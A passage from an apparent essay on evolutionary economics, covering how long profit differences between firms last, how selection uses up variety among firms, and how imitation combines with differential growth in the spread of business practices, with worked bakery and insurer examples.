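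Innovative firms may take years to bring a product to market, and patient investors can keep them alive until then, so a year of low productivity need not slow their growth. A general decline in responsiveness would instead mean that selection itself has weakened. But such a decline cannot explain all the evidence, because the French data begin in 1989 and already show a weak link.

Bottazzi and colleagues suspect that competition leaves owners considerable freedom. Customers have limited information and many owners are content with a satisfactory profit, so firms of very different efficiency can survive, some expanding and others not. In their multi-year regressions, adding a constant for each firm raises the explained variance in growth to 60 or 70 percent in most industries. This overstates the importance of lasting differences between firms, because with only three periods per firm the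 constants would explain about a third of the variance even if growth were entirely random. Even allowing for this, traits that accounts do not record could explain much of the variation in growth.

### Several traits at once

An owner's willingness to expand can outweigh a profit advantage. Suppose that users of a practice have a margin of 12 percent and a k of 0.2, while non-users have a margin of 10 percent and a k of 0.5. The users grow by 2.4 percent a year and the non-users by 5 percent, so the more profitable practice loses ground. When k differs between the groups, the growth gap becomes

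g = k̄ (m_A − m_B) + m̄ (k_A − k_B)

where k̄ and m̄ are the averages of the two groups' values. The advantage in margin contributes 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points, and the difference in willingness to expand contributes 11 × (−0.3) = −3.3 points. The second term is often the larger one, because it multiplies the whole margin and not just the difference between margins.

The same thing happens with any two traits that both affect growth. If fitness is β_1 z_1 + β_2 z_2 plus luck, then

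Cov(z_1, f) = β_1 Var(z_1) + β_2 Cov(z_1, z_2)

Let z_1 be the logarithm of productivity, with a standard deviation of 0.5, about what Dosi and colleagues found within French and German industries. Let z_2 be the fraction of profit a firm reinvests, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose β_1 is 0.1, β_2 is 0.2, and more productive firms reinvest less, with a correlation of −0.5. The direct effect of productivity is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 a year. The effect through reinvestment is 0.2 × (−0.075) = −0.015, so the total effect is 0.010 a year.

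A regression on productivity alone would give a slope of 0.04, less than half the true direct effect of 0.1. Including reinvestment would correct the slope, but few data sets record how much an owner wants to grow. Selection in this market is strong, since it favours firms that are both productive and eager to expand. Even so, average productivity rises by only about 1 percent a year, not 2.5, and a better regression would explain that slow pace but not change it.

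## How long profit differences last

Selection takes decades to spread a practice even when its users grow several percentage points a year faster than other firms, so the advantage behind that growth must also last for decades. Dennis Mueller began the research on how long profit differences between firms last with a 1977 paper and a 1986 book, *Profits in the Long Run*. Economic theory predicts that high profits attract rivals, who offer similar products at lower prices until profits fall to the normal rate. It also predicts that low profits drive investors away, so the firm must improve enough to earn the normal rate or close.

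### The standard model

Studies usually measure a firm's profit rate as its profit divided by its total assets. Many then express it as a proportional deviation, y, from a norm such as the median of all firms, so that y = 0.5 means a profit rate 50 percent above the norm. The standard model is

this year's y = α + λ × (last year's y) + luck

Here λ (lambda) is the fraction of last year's deviation that carries over, and α is a constant for each firm.

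Suppose the normal profit rate is 10 percent and Ash Bakery earns 15 percent, so y is 0.5. If α is zero and λ is 0.5, Ash can expect to earn 12.5 percent next year and 11.25 percent the year after. The half-life of a deviation is ln 0.5 / ln λ, which is one year when λ is 0.5, about three years when it is 0.8, and five months when it is 0.2.

If α is not zero, the deviation moves towards a long-run level of α/(1 − λ). With an α of 0.1, Ash can expect a profit rate of 13.5 percent next year and 12.75 percent the year after, settling eventually at 12 percent. The distance to that level still halves every year, but convergence to the norm is incomplete because Ash stays 20 percent above it. A low λ therefore shows that temporary gains and losses fade quickly, but lasting differences can still be large.

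### Estimates by country and period

In a 1986 book, Mueller found an average λ of 0.49 for US companies. *The Persistence of Abnormal Returns* (Puziak, 2017) lists later estimates. Mueller's 1990 estimate for the US was 0.18. In *The Persistence of Profits*, Geroski and Jacquemin (1988) found 0.49 for the UK and 0.41 for France and West Germany. Later studies found 0.42 for banks in 65 countries, between 0.06 and 0.23 for food manufacturers in five European countries, and between 0.42 and 0.89 across 33 OECD countries. Most of these values imply half-lives of a year or less, but 0.89 implies six years.

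Some of this variation comes from method. Mueller measured profits against an economy-wide norm in 1986 but not in 1990. In *Successful in the Long Run*, Hirsch (2018) combined 36 papers and found moderate persistence overall, with estimates that depended on the country, period and statistical technique. He also found that journals favour results showing persistence, so the published average is probably too high.

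In *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US*, Gschwandtner (2004) applied the same method to four samples of American manufacturers. The table shows how far profits in the most and least profitable thirds of firms were from the norm in the first three years, and the long-run level the model projects for them. A figure below −100 percent means a loss.

| Period | Companies | Mean λ | Top third, start | Top third, long run | Bottom third, start | Bottom third, long run |
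|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 88 | 0.22 | +39% | +15% | −41% | −34% |
| 1960–80 | 137 | 0.18 | +73% | +42% | −137% | −39% |
| 1970–90 | 101 | 0.02 | +95% | +43% | −233% | −61% |
| 1980–99 | 92 | 0.04 | +106% | +70% | −165% | −84% |

Gschwandtner attributes the fall in λ to stronger competition after the US economy opened to imports. But the long-run gap between the top and bottom thirds grew from 49 to 154 percent of the norm. Part of that increase may come from a fall in the norm, since the same gap in percentage points would then be a larger percentage of the norm. Even so, the table doesn't support the idea that competition was removing lasting differences.

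The low values of λ also require careful interpretation. In the 1970–90 sample, 43 percent of the companies had a negative λ, meaning their profits tended to swing from one side of their long-run level to the other. Short series also bias estimates of λ downward, by roughly (1 + 3λ)/T for a series of T years. With 20 years of data and a true λ of 0.2, the estimate is about 0.08 too low.

### Survivors and companies that disappeared

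Only companies that lasted fifty years have fifty years of accounts, and such companies may be unusually stable. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run*, therefore compared 85 large US manufacturers that survived from 1950 to 1999 with 72 that were among the largest 500 in 1950 but later disappeared. The mean λ was 0.34 for the survivors and about 0.2 for the others.

The most profitable third of the survivors started 47 percent above the norm and had a long-run level 35 percent above it. Among the companies that disappeared, the top third started 45 percent above the norm, but their long-run level was only 9 percent above it. The least profitable survivors moved from 30 to 14 percent below the norm, while the least profitable companies that disappeared went from 37 to 41 percent below. A panel of survivors therefore overstates how long high profits last and understates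 how long low profits last.

A company can disappear from the data without having failed. Most large companies that leave do so through a merger or takeover, and nine of the 72 companies had long-run profits significantly above the norm.

In *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run*, Cable and Gschwandtner (2004) studied 156 US companies over the same fifty years. Under the standard model, 46 percent had not converged on the norm. Under a more flexible method, which can follow trends and other complicated movements in profits, the figure was nearly 70 percent.

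### The limits of accounting profit

Yearly profits are noisy, which makes lasting differences between firms look short-lived. In Puziak's data on 5,303 Polish manufacturers from 2006 to 2014, firms' profit rates in one year had an average correlation of 0.53 with their profit rates in the next. If every difference shrank to 53 percent of its size each year, the correlation between profit rates eight years apart would be less than 0.01, but it was 0.17.

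The correlations at every gap from one to eight years fit a different pattern, in which about 40 percent of the variance in profit rates is noise that lasts a single year and the rest fades by about 15 percent a year. The part that matters for selection therefore has a half-life of just over four years, compared with about one year for a λ of 0.53. These firms all survived the nine years, and that period is too short to show whether some of the differences are permanent.

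Other errors in the accounts last for years. Accountants usually treat spending on research and advertising as a cost rather than an asset, so a drug maker can report a high profit rate for decades without earning an unusual return on everything its owners invested. When a company buys a profitable rival at a high price, it adds that price to its assets, which lowers its profit rate even though neither business has changed. Frank and Gao (2025) show in *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits* that well-known papers define profit differently, which helps explain why some report that US profits are rising and others that they are falling.

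### One distribution for all survivors

Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, studied the whole distribution of profit rates and reached a more radical conclusion. They used data on 5,266 listed US companies outside banking from 1980 to 2012. The 498 that lasted the whole period held, on average, 72 percent of the sample's assets. In every year, these survivors' profit rates (operating income divided by total assets) followed nearly the same curve, a Laplace distribution:

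density at profit rate x = (1/2σ) e^(−|x − m|/σ)

The median profit rate, m, was 9.5 percent, and the average distance from it, σ, was 5.8 percentage points. Half of the profit rates were within 4 points of the median, and the number further out halved with every additional 4 points.

Mundt and colleagues argue that a surviving company's profit rates over 33 years have the same distribution as all survivors' profit rates in a single year. This property, called ergodicity, implies that every survivor has good and bad years in the same proportions and none has a lasting advantage. In their model, random shocks move a company's profit rate while competition pulls it towards 9.5 percent. The pull is equally strong at any distance from that rate, whereas in the standard model it grows with distance. Companies differ only in how quickly their profit rates move.

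Among companies with shorter lives, the larger and more productive ones earned more, but this relationship faded among those with at least 26 years of data. Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2016), in *Gibrat's Law Redux*, had already found that a single random process could describe the profit rates of all surviving companies but not their growth rates.

The tests clearly rejected the common curve for only nine of the 498 survivors, including two trusts largely sheltered from competition. But with only 33 observations per company, a company that takes decades to return to the norm looks much like one with a permanent advantage. Gschwandtner firmly rejected the hypothesis that all 85 of her survivors were heading for the same long-run profit rate. Lasting differences among old, large companies are probably smaller than the standard model suggests, but they are unlikely to be zero.

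Mundt and colleagues suggest that selection may have produced this uniformity, because bankruptcies and takeovers remove companies whose profits stay far from the norm. One of their nine exceptions, the consistently profitable St. Jude Medical, became part of another survivor, Abbott Laboratories, in 2017.

### How long leaders stay on top

*Top productivity dynamics* (Amundsen and Poschke, 2022, revised 2026) follows the most productive 1 percent of firms in each narrow industry. The data cover 70,159 Canadian firms from 2002 to 2014 and 115,781 firms in eight European countries from 2005 to 2022. The last column of the table gives the prediction of a model in which every firm keeps 76 percent of its productivity advantage or disadvantage each year.

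| Still in the top 1% after | Canada | Europe | Single-λ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 51% | 62% | 33% |
| 5 years | 27% | 41% | 5% |

After twelve years, 18 percent of the Canadian leaders were still in the top 1 percent and half were in the top 10 percent. These samples contain only firms with complete records, but adding the other Canadian firms only lowered the one-year and five-year figures to 49 and 24 percent.

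Nevertheless, about half of the Canadian firms that ever reached the top 1 percent spent only one year there. Firms in their first year at the top had a 38 percent chance of staying for another year, while those with at least four years there had a 78 percent chance.

Amundsen and Poschke distinguish three hidden types of firm. About 60 percent of Canadian firms keep 79 percent of a productivity gap each year. Another 14 percent have highly variable productivity and keep only 30 percent, so they often reach the top by luck and soon fall back. The remaining 26 percent keep 93 percent, which gives a half-life of nine years, and their long-run productivity is about 23 percent higher than that of the first group. A single λ for the whole economy therefore understates how long gaps last among these more productive firms.

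High profits are harder to keep than large size. Frank and Gao found that, among listed US companies from 1971 to 2022, only 33 percent of the most profitable fifth were still in that fifth five years later, while 30 percent had left the data. Of the largest fifth, 70 percent kept their place. The rates since 2000 are almost the same.

Japan's most profitable companies seem more entrenched than America's because fewer of them disappear, not because their profits fade more slowly. Of the Japanese companies that began in the most profitable fifth, 41 percent stayed there for five years and 12 percent left the data. In the same source, 28 percent of the American leaders left. Among the companies that remained in the data, nearly half in each country kept their place.

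### Entry barriers or new advantages

Lasting profits may mean that competition is weak. Patents, high start-up costs or control of a good site can keep rivals out even when profits are high. Gschwandtner found some signs of this over the fifty years, as survivors' profits tended to fade more slowly in concentrated industries. Markkanen, in *Persistence of Market Power*, found that Finnish firms with high markups tend to keep them, and that new firms entering an industry do not lower its markups.

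A firm can also keep its profits high under strong competition by finding a new advantage each time rivals copy the last one. Frank and Gao find that turnover among the top companies has not slowed, which fits this explanation better than the claim that leading American companies have become entrenched since 2000.

These explanations are hard to tell apart. Geroski and Jacquemin note that the threat of entry or imitation can affect profits even if neither happens. The chance that a third bakery will open may keep Ash's prices down, so a market without new firms can still be competitive. Glen, Lee and Singh (2003), in *Corporate profitability and the dynamics of competition in emerging markets*, were surprised to find less persistence in seven developing countries than in advanced ones. Markkanen concludes that the Finnish data cannot show whether firms with high markups are gaining share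 because they are more productive or because they face little competition.

The reason a firm stays more profitable than others affects which of its traits selection spreads. If a patent protects the firm, all its practices spread as it grows, including useless ones. If the firm keeps finding new advantages, its lasting trait is the ability to innovate, and any particular practice may help it for only a few years.

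### Time to compound and time to survive

A practice that spreads only through the growth of the firms using it gains little share from a temporary advantage. If its users outgrow other firms by 10 percentage points in the first year, and a fraction λ of this gap carries over from each year to the next, the log odds of the practice rise by at most 0.10/(1 − λ) in total, however long the process continues.

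| λ | Half-life of the advantage | Total rise in log odds | Final share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 months | 0.13 | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 1 year | 0.20 | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 3 years | 0.50 | 1.6% |
| 0.93 | 10 years | 1.43 | 4.0% |

Reaching half the market requires a rise of 4.6. Even an advantage with a ten-year half-life provides less than a third of that, so reaching half depends on the part of the advantage that never fades. If three-quarters of the initial gap were permanent, as with the profits of Gschwandtner's best survivors, the practice would reach half the market in about 60 years. This estimate assumes that growth fully follows profit, but the evidence on that link is weak.

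Lasting profit differences also let firms with costly practices survive. Suppose an insurer with the median profit rate on Mundt and colleagues' curve pays people to approve every claim, at a yearly cost of 2 percent of its assets. Its profit rate drops from 9.5 to 7.5 percent, which is still higher than about 35 percent of the rates on the curve. The curve also implies that about one in ten of these long-lived companies makes an operating loss in a given year. Gschwandtner's least profitable survivors earned, on average, 15 percent less than the norm for half a century.

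An insurer could therefore keep human review for decades, though it would lose market share if the cost slowed its growth. An insurer that dropped human review and paid out on too many bad claims could also last for years, so competition may be slow to reveal which insurer chose better.

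## How selection uses up variety, and what renews it

Profit differences between firms can last for decades, yet selection should eventually eliminate the differences it acts on. As the fastest-growing firms take over a market, their rivals shrink towards nothing, and once only one kind of firm is left, selection has nothing to act on. How soon this happens depends on how the variance of fitness changes.

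### The equation for the variance

By Fisher's principle, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness, V = Σ s_i (f_i − F)². If every f_i stays fixed, V can change only because the shares move and because the average, F, moves with them:

dV/dt = Σ (ds_i/dt) (f_i − F)² − 2 (dF/dt) Σ s_i (f_i − F)

The last sum is zero, because distances from a weighted mean cancel out. Putting the replicator equation into the first sum gives

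dV/dt = Σ s_i (f_i − F)³

The right-hand side is the third central moment of fitness. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation from the mean and gives outliers a very large weight, so the variance rises when a few firms grow much faster than the rest and falls when a few lag far behind.

In the town with the bakeries Dogwood, Elm and Fir, the third moment is 0.0000255, so the variance of 0.000925 initially rises by almost 3 percent a year. The table shows the three bakeries over a century at constant growth rates.

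| Year | Fir's share | Mean growth | Variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.5% | 9.3 |
| 16 | 42% | 6.2% | 11.7 |
| 40 | 77% | 8.6% | 6.9 |
| 60 | 91% | 9.5% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 99% | 9.9% | 0.3 |

While Fir is small, most of the market grows at close to the average rate, and each point of share that Fir gains puts more of the market far from that average. Once Fir dominates, the average is close to Fir's growth rate, and slower-growing firms hold little of the market. If Fir had started with 1 percent of the market and Dogwood with 69 percent, the variance in growth rates would have risen for about 65 years and nearly quadrupled before it fell.

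Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, call variance the fuel of selection. With two practices, the variance is g² p(1 − p), which is largest when each has half the market. A rare but superior practice therefore increases the variance as it spreads, until it reaches half the market, and reduces it after that.

### Forecasting from today's differences

The third moment changes too. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari, 2025) describes the whole chain of changes using cumulants, a series of numbers that characterize the shape of a distribution. The first three are the mean, the variance and the third central moment. When fitnesses are fixed, each cumulant changes at a rate equal to the next one.

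Next year's average yearly growth factor equals the average of this year's squared factors divided by the average of this year's factors. For the three bakeries, this gives the same rise of 0.0885 points as Fisher's principle. Higher powers of the factors give the averages for later years, so if growth rates stay fixed, a complete list of today's shares and growth rates is enough to forecast any future year. But higher powers depend more on the few fastest growers, so a small error in measuring their growth can spoil a long forecast.

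Smerlak and Youssef (2015), in *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics*, show how variety declines in a very large population. If fitness has an upper limit and some members lie arbitrarily close to it, the variance eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², so doubling the elapsed time cuts it to a quarter. In a market of three firms, the variance eventually falls faster. Fir's last serious rival, Elm, grows 5 percentage points more slowly, so the variance ends up falling by about 5 percent a year.

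A bell curve of fitness is an exception. It is symmetrical, so its third moment is zero and its variance never changes. The variance can stay constant only because a true bell curve has no upper limit, so there are always fitter members, however rare. An industry doesn't have an endless supply of better firms unless somebody keeps creating them.

### What innovation and error add

Smerlak and Youssef include new differences by letting members of the population change at random. If a fraction u of the market changes each year, and each change shifts a firm's growth rate by an amount Δ, then

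dV/dt = Σ s_i (f_i − F)³ + u × (average of Δ²)

Because Δ is squared, a harmful change adds as much to the variance as a helpful one of the same size. In year 40 of the bakery example, selection reduces the variance by 0.0000276 a year. To offset that, bakeries together holding only 1.1 percent of the market would have to make a change each year that raised or lowered their growth by 5 percentage points.

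Mistakes alone can keep a population varied. Suppose that each year firms that together hold 2 percent of the market make a lasting error, and that no firm ever innovates. In Smerlak and Youssef's model, average growth settles 2 points below that of the error-free firms, however severe the errors are. Error-free firms lose 2 percent of their market share a year to new errors, so they can keep their share steady only by outgrowing the average by 2 points. A worse error does more damage, but selection removes it sooner. If each error lowers growth by 10 points, the variance in growth rates settles at 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

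Ahmed and colleagues confirmed the equivalent rule for separate generations in a simulation based on influenza. When 20 percent of offspring carried a new harmful mutation, average fitness settled at 80 percent of the maximum. Firms should lose less fitness to harmful changes than viruses do, because an owner can notice a mistake and undo it.

### Selection for the middle or the extremes

More growth always means more fitness, but other traits may work best at an intermediate value. Andersen and Holm therefore distinguish three kinds of selection by their effect on a trait z. Directional selection moves the trait's mean, stabilizing selection lowers its variance, and diversifying selection raises its variance. The covariance rule measures directional selection. The covariance between fitness and the squared distance from the mean, (z − Z)², distinguishes the other two, since it is negative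 when selection is stabilizing and positive when it is diversifying.

The examples come from a factory that pays workers by the piece. If stacking goods higher speeds up the work, stacks get higher on average. If a five-minute break every hour is best, breaks converge on five minutes. If there are two good ways to fit a pair of parts together, workers who specialize in either one outpace those who switch between them, so the workforce splits into two groups.

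Andersen and Holm simulated four rounds of selection on a population of 1,000 members whose traits never changed. The trait values started evenly spread, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Which values are fittest | Mean after four rounds | Variance after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The highest | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| The middle | 0 | 0.45 |
| Both extremes | 0 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 above the starting mean | 0.59 | 0.39 |

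Selection uses up variance even when the highest values are fittest. Measured from the old mean, the spread grows by 0.16, because members at the far upper end gain the most. But the mean has moved by 0.69, and measuring from the new mean subtracts the square of that shift, 0.48, so the variance falls overall.

The first and last rows look alike, although in the last one the mean will soon stop rising. A rising mean and a falling variance are therefore not enough to predict where a trait is heading. If insurers automated more of their claims every year and became more alike, that could be because full automation works best or because some intermediate level does. The best level can also change with conditions, so a settled industry can begin to shift again.

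### A model with both learning and selection

In the model by Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito, learning replaces the variety that selection removes. Each period has four steps:

1. Every existing firm draws a random percentage and raises its productivity by that much.
2. Market shares follow the quasi-replicator, with χ = 1.
3. Firms whose shares have shrunk to almost nothing close.
4. An equal number of new firms enter, with productivities that differ at random from the industry average.

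Each draw multiplies the firm's current productivity, so the effects of past luck persist. Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito compare this baseline with two other regimes, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In Mark I, existing firms never learn and only entrants bring anything new. In Mark II, better firms learn faster because the model multiplies each draw by the firm's relative productivity raised to a power γ (gamma). A firm 20 percent more productive than average makes improvements 20 percent larger when γ = 1 and 44 percent larger when γ = 2.

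Each version of the model ran 50 times for 500 periods. The baseline reproduced several patterns found in real industries. Productivity gaps between firms stayed wide, and the correlation between a firm's productivity in one period and the next was 0.97, compared with 0.8 to 1 in real data. Small firms far outnumbered large ones, large firms grew more steadily, and market shares never stabilized.

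The model also produced more extreme growth rates than a bell curve would. Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito measure this with a number b, which is 2 for a bell curve and 1 for the Laplace distribution, the tent-shaped curve that fits the growth of real firms.

| Regime | Average b |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.54 |
| Mark I: only entrants bring novelty | 1.40 |
| Mark II, γ = 1 | 1.37 |
| Mark II, γ = 1.5 | 1.29 |
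| Mark II, γ = 2 | 1.18 |
| Mark II, γ = 3 | 0.81 |

Growth rates depart from the bell curve even in Mark I, because one firm's gain in share is always another's loss. In the baseline the departure is modest, and in many runs a statistical test could not rule out a bell curve. Cumulative learning has the largest effect on the departure. In Mark II, raising the strength of selection, χ, from 0.2 to 2 made growth rates four times as spread out but hardly changed b, which stayed between 1.36 and 1.46. Weak selection did change the spread of productivity, with many inefficient firms surviving at χ = 0.2, as they do in real industries.

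Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito conclude that successful firms in real markets learn much faster than others. But they also describe a model by Giulio Bottazzi and Angelo Secchi that produces the Laplace distribution of growth rates without any differences in productivity, so the distribution's shape is weak evidence for their conclusion. In that model, firms win new business in proportion to what they have already won that year, as in Simon's urn model.

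### When all variety comes from entrants

Variety can last even if existing firms don't learn. In *A Baseline Model of Industry Evolution* (Winter, Kaniovski and Dosi, 1997), no firm learns, and entrants draw their efficiency at random from a fixed set of values. Firms reinvest part of their profits, their equipment wears out, and a firm closes once its capital falls below a threshold.

In the simulation, efficient firms need one unit of capital for each unit of output, and inefficient firms need three. Between zero and three firms of each type enter every period, regardless of profits. The average price settles at a level where even efficient firms slowly shrink. By a rough calculation from the simulation's settings, they shrink by about 1.6 percent a period, while inefficient firms shrink by about 20 percent. An average efficient entrant therefore lasts about 70 periods and an inefficient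 one about five. Inefficient firms hold only 2 or 3 percent of the industry's capacity, but they never disappear because new ones keep entering.

Winter and colleagues prove that if new firms enter steadily, every firm, however efficient, eventually dies. They compare the lasting mix of types to the Hardy–Weinberg laws of genetics. A closer parallel is the balance between mutation and selection, in which harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes them.

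*Modeling Industrial Dynamics with Innovative Entrants* (Winter, Kaniovski and Dosi, 1998), a sequel, lets entrants draw from techniques that improve over time, though existing firms still never learn. Continual turnover, fluctuating prices and unequal firm sizes appear in both models, so none of these patterns is evidence of innovation. Unlimited growth in output does require innovation, and it occurs when entrants need less and less capital per unit of output. If entrants save only labour, the cost of equipment and the limits of demand normally cap output.

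If entry stopped in the 1997 model, inefficient firms would die out and only one type would remain. In the baseline model of Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito, existing firms would keep drawing new improvements and stay different from one another even without entry.

In real markets, new firms serve as experiments, many of them short-lived. Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito cite evidence that 20 to 40 percent of new firms die within two years and that only 40 to 50 percent survive beyond their seventh year.

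### Are real firms becoming more alike?

Large productivity differences within industries appear to persist. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey reported that, in a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In the labour productivity data that Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito present, the most productive firms are about four log points above the least productive, a ratio of roughly 55 to 1, and the gap does not shrink over time.

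Extreme firms make such differences hard to summarize. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (Yang, Heinrich and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2025) uses a Lévy alpha-stable distribution. Every distribution in this family except the bell curve has infinite variance. The variance in a sample of such data depends heavily on which extreme firms happen to be in it, so ratios between percentiles are more dependable.

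Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, studied all private Swedish firms that ever employed anyone, from 1997 to 2017. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 7.4 times as large as one at the 25th in 1997, and 12.2 times as large in 2017. Growing differences between firms of the same age accounted for 89 percent of the increase. These differences widened among older firms but not among young ones. Gaps in growth that last add up as firms age, so this is the pattern one would expect if such gaps had become larger.

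Kondziella attributes the change to widening gaps in productivity. In a model of competing firms, wider gaps reproduced the pattern by age, while cheaper expansion and higher barriers to entry did not. The model does not measure productivity directly, but two studies Kondziella cites do. Dan Andrews and co-authors found that the productivity gap between the world's most productive firms and the rest widened during the 2000s, and Giuseppe Berlingieri and co-authors found a similar divergence within many OECD countries.

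Wide gaps could also mean that selection has weakened, as in the simulations with a low χ. Kondziella considers whether low interest rates have weakened it by keeping unproductive firms alive. If so, size differences should have grown most in industries that rely on borrowing to buy equipment, but they grew least there. This counts against cheap credit as the cause, though selection could have weakened for other reasons.

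American research by Ryan Decker and co-authors seems to point the other way, since they find that growth rates have become less spread out. Kondziella suggests that growth may have become more persistent, with the same firms doing well year after year. If so, the lasting part of the variance in growth, on which selection depends, may have risen even though the total has fallen. Meanwhile, entry is renewing less of the Swedish economy, where the share of firms less than two years old fell from 14.9 to 10.4 percent.

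A technology that every firm can buy does not necessarily make firms more alike. Berlingieri and co-authors link the widening productivity gaps to digitalization, although digital tools are widely available. The same reasoning applies to shared AI models. If a shared model raised every firm's growth by the same amount, it would change neither the variance in growth rates nor market shares. The model would reduce variety if it helped weak firms most, and increase variety if well-run firms made better use of it.

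## Imitation and differential growth combined

Firms also become more alike by copying one another, and copying can spread a practice much faster than the growth of the firms that already use it. Birch Bakery could start a second daily baking within weeks of noticing the evening queue at Ash, whereas Ash would need many years to outgrow Birch. In the Price equation, such a switch is part of the within-firm effect, but a forecast of how fast a practice will spread has to include it.

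### From random meetings to the replicator equation

Suppose that every firm occasionally compares its profit with that of another firm chosen at random. It copies the other firm's practice only if that firm earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. In *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024) credit this rule to a 1992 paper by Dirk Helbing and show that it leads to the replicator equation.

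For two practices the argument is short. A practice gains when a non-user looks at a user. The observer is a non-user with probability 1 − p, and the firm it looks at is a user with probability p. Users look at non-users equally often, and some of them drop the practice as a result. The net effect is

dp/dt = κ (π_A − π_B) p (1 − p)

where π_A and π_B are the average profits of users and non-users. The constant κ (kappa) depends on how often firms look at others and how readily they copy. The product κ (π_A − π_B) is the imitation rate, c, the yearly rate at which copying, net of abandonment, raises the odds that a unit of the market uses the practice.

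Firms usually see only a rival's latest results, which may depend a lot on luck. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, shows that this does not matter in a large population as long as the probability of copying is proportional to the profit gap. Suppose bakeries with a second baking earn a margin of 20 percent in one year out of four and 4 percent in the others, an average of 8 percent, while the rest always earn 6 percent. The bakeries with a second baking are 14 points ahead in a quarter of comparisons and 2 points behind in the rest. Net copying of the practice is therefore proportional to 0.25 × 14 − 0.75 × 2 = 2 points, the difference in average margins.

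Other copying rules can reverse the outcome. If bakeries were equally likely to copy any rival that did better, however small the gap, the second baking method would lose three users for every one it gained, even though it pays more on average. Fontanari points out that copying rules do not lead to the replicator equation unless the chance of copying is proportional to the gap.

If p is a market share rather than a fraction of firms, the equation's derivation also assumes that firms notice rivals in proportion to their size and that large firms copy as readily as small ones. Copying, like growth, cannot introduce a strategy that no firm uses yet. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey of such models, calls imitation "non-innovative" for this reason.

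### Adding the two rates

Growth and copying change the share of a practice at the same time, and over a short period their effects add up:

dp/dt = g p (1 − p) + c p (1 − p) = (g + c) p (1 − p)

The log odds now rise by g + c a year, so the takeover time is the change in log odds divided by g + c. The table shows the effect of adding copying to a growth gap of 3 percentage points.

| Growth gap, g | Imitation rate, c | Years from 1% to 50% | Part of the rise due to growth |
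|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 153 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 77 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 35 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 11 | 7% |

An imitation rate of 0.40 could mean that each non-user looks at two other firms a year and copies one in five of the users it sees, and that no user gives the practice up. Copying alone would take 11.5 years at that rate, so the users' faster growth shortens the time by less than a year.

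Evidence on new technology suggests that such rates are realistic. Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study covered 12 innovations in four industries. Metcalfe (2005) reports in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that an important innovation took 5 to 10 years on average, and often longer, to be adopted by half of the firms in an industry. If one firm in twenty uses an innovation at the start, the odds of use must grow at a rate of 0.29 to 0.59 a year for half to use it in 5 to 10 years. These figures count firms that had begun to use an innovation, not the output they made with it, so they overstate how fast market share moved.

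The imitation rate can also be negative, because the practice that makes firms grow faster may not be the one that looks more profitable to other firms. Ash grew faster than Birch, but it earned 10 percent on its sales while Birch earned 15 percent, so a bakery that copied its most profitable rival would copy Birch and bake once a day. With g = 0.03 and c = −0.02, a practice would take 460 years to go from 1 to 50 percent, and with c below −0.03 it would decline.

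### Models that join growth and copying

Several economists built both processes into models during the 1980s. Iwai (1984), in *Schumpeterian dynamics*, describes an industry by how its firms are distributed over better and worse production methods. A firm is more likely to copy a better method when more firms already use it. Copying alone would eventually bring every firm to the best known method, but firms occasionally innovate and the rest have to catch up again, so the industry settles into a stable spread of efficiency. This spread persists when the second part of the study adds what Iwai calls "economic selection", in which firms with lower costs expand their capacity faster.

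In *An Evolutionary Model with Interaction between Development and Adoption of New Technologies*, Polterovich and Henkin reach a similar result with an equation they can solve exactly. The distribution of efficiency across firms converges, from any starting distribution, on a logistic wave that moves towards higher efficiency without changing shape. Their model accounts for both S-shaped diffusion and permanent differences in efficiency between firms.

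In Soete and Turner's *Technology Diffusion and the Rate of Technical Change* (1984), many techniques compete for capital. Owners reinvest profits in the technique that earned them, and they also move capital from less profitable techniques to more profitable ones. If both flows are proportional to profit rates, the share s_i of capital in technique i follows

ds_i/dt = (k + κ) s_i (r_i − R)

where r_i is the technique's profit rate, R is the share-weighted average, k measures reinvestment and κ measures switching. The steps that led to Fisher's principle then show that R rises at the rate (k + κ) Var(r). Switching speeds up technical change, but the speed still depends on how much profit rates differ. If every technique earned the same, owners would have no reason to switch.

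Silverberg and colleagues' 1988 model relies on firms' decisions rather than random meetings. Each firm owns equipment of various ages and must decide when to move to a new technology. Firms become better at the new technology by using it, and some of what they learn spills over to their rivals. An early adopter makes mistakes that later adopters can avoid, but a firm that waits too long loses customers to rivals that are already skilled. Firms decide by rules of thumb that depend on their expectations about the technology. Silverberg and colleagues argue that nobody can be sure whether it is rational to adopt early or late, and that this uncertainty keeps firms varied enough to produce the near-logistic curves in their simulations.

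The balance between growth and copying in that model depends on the kind of knowledge. Porcile Meirelles explains that if followers can close the gap quickly, the technology spreads mainly because they learn. If the knowledge is hard to write down, builds on earlier experience and is easy to protect, the market concentrates sooner and the technology spreads by selection.

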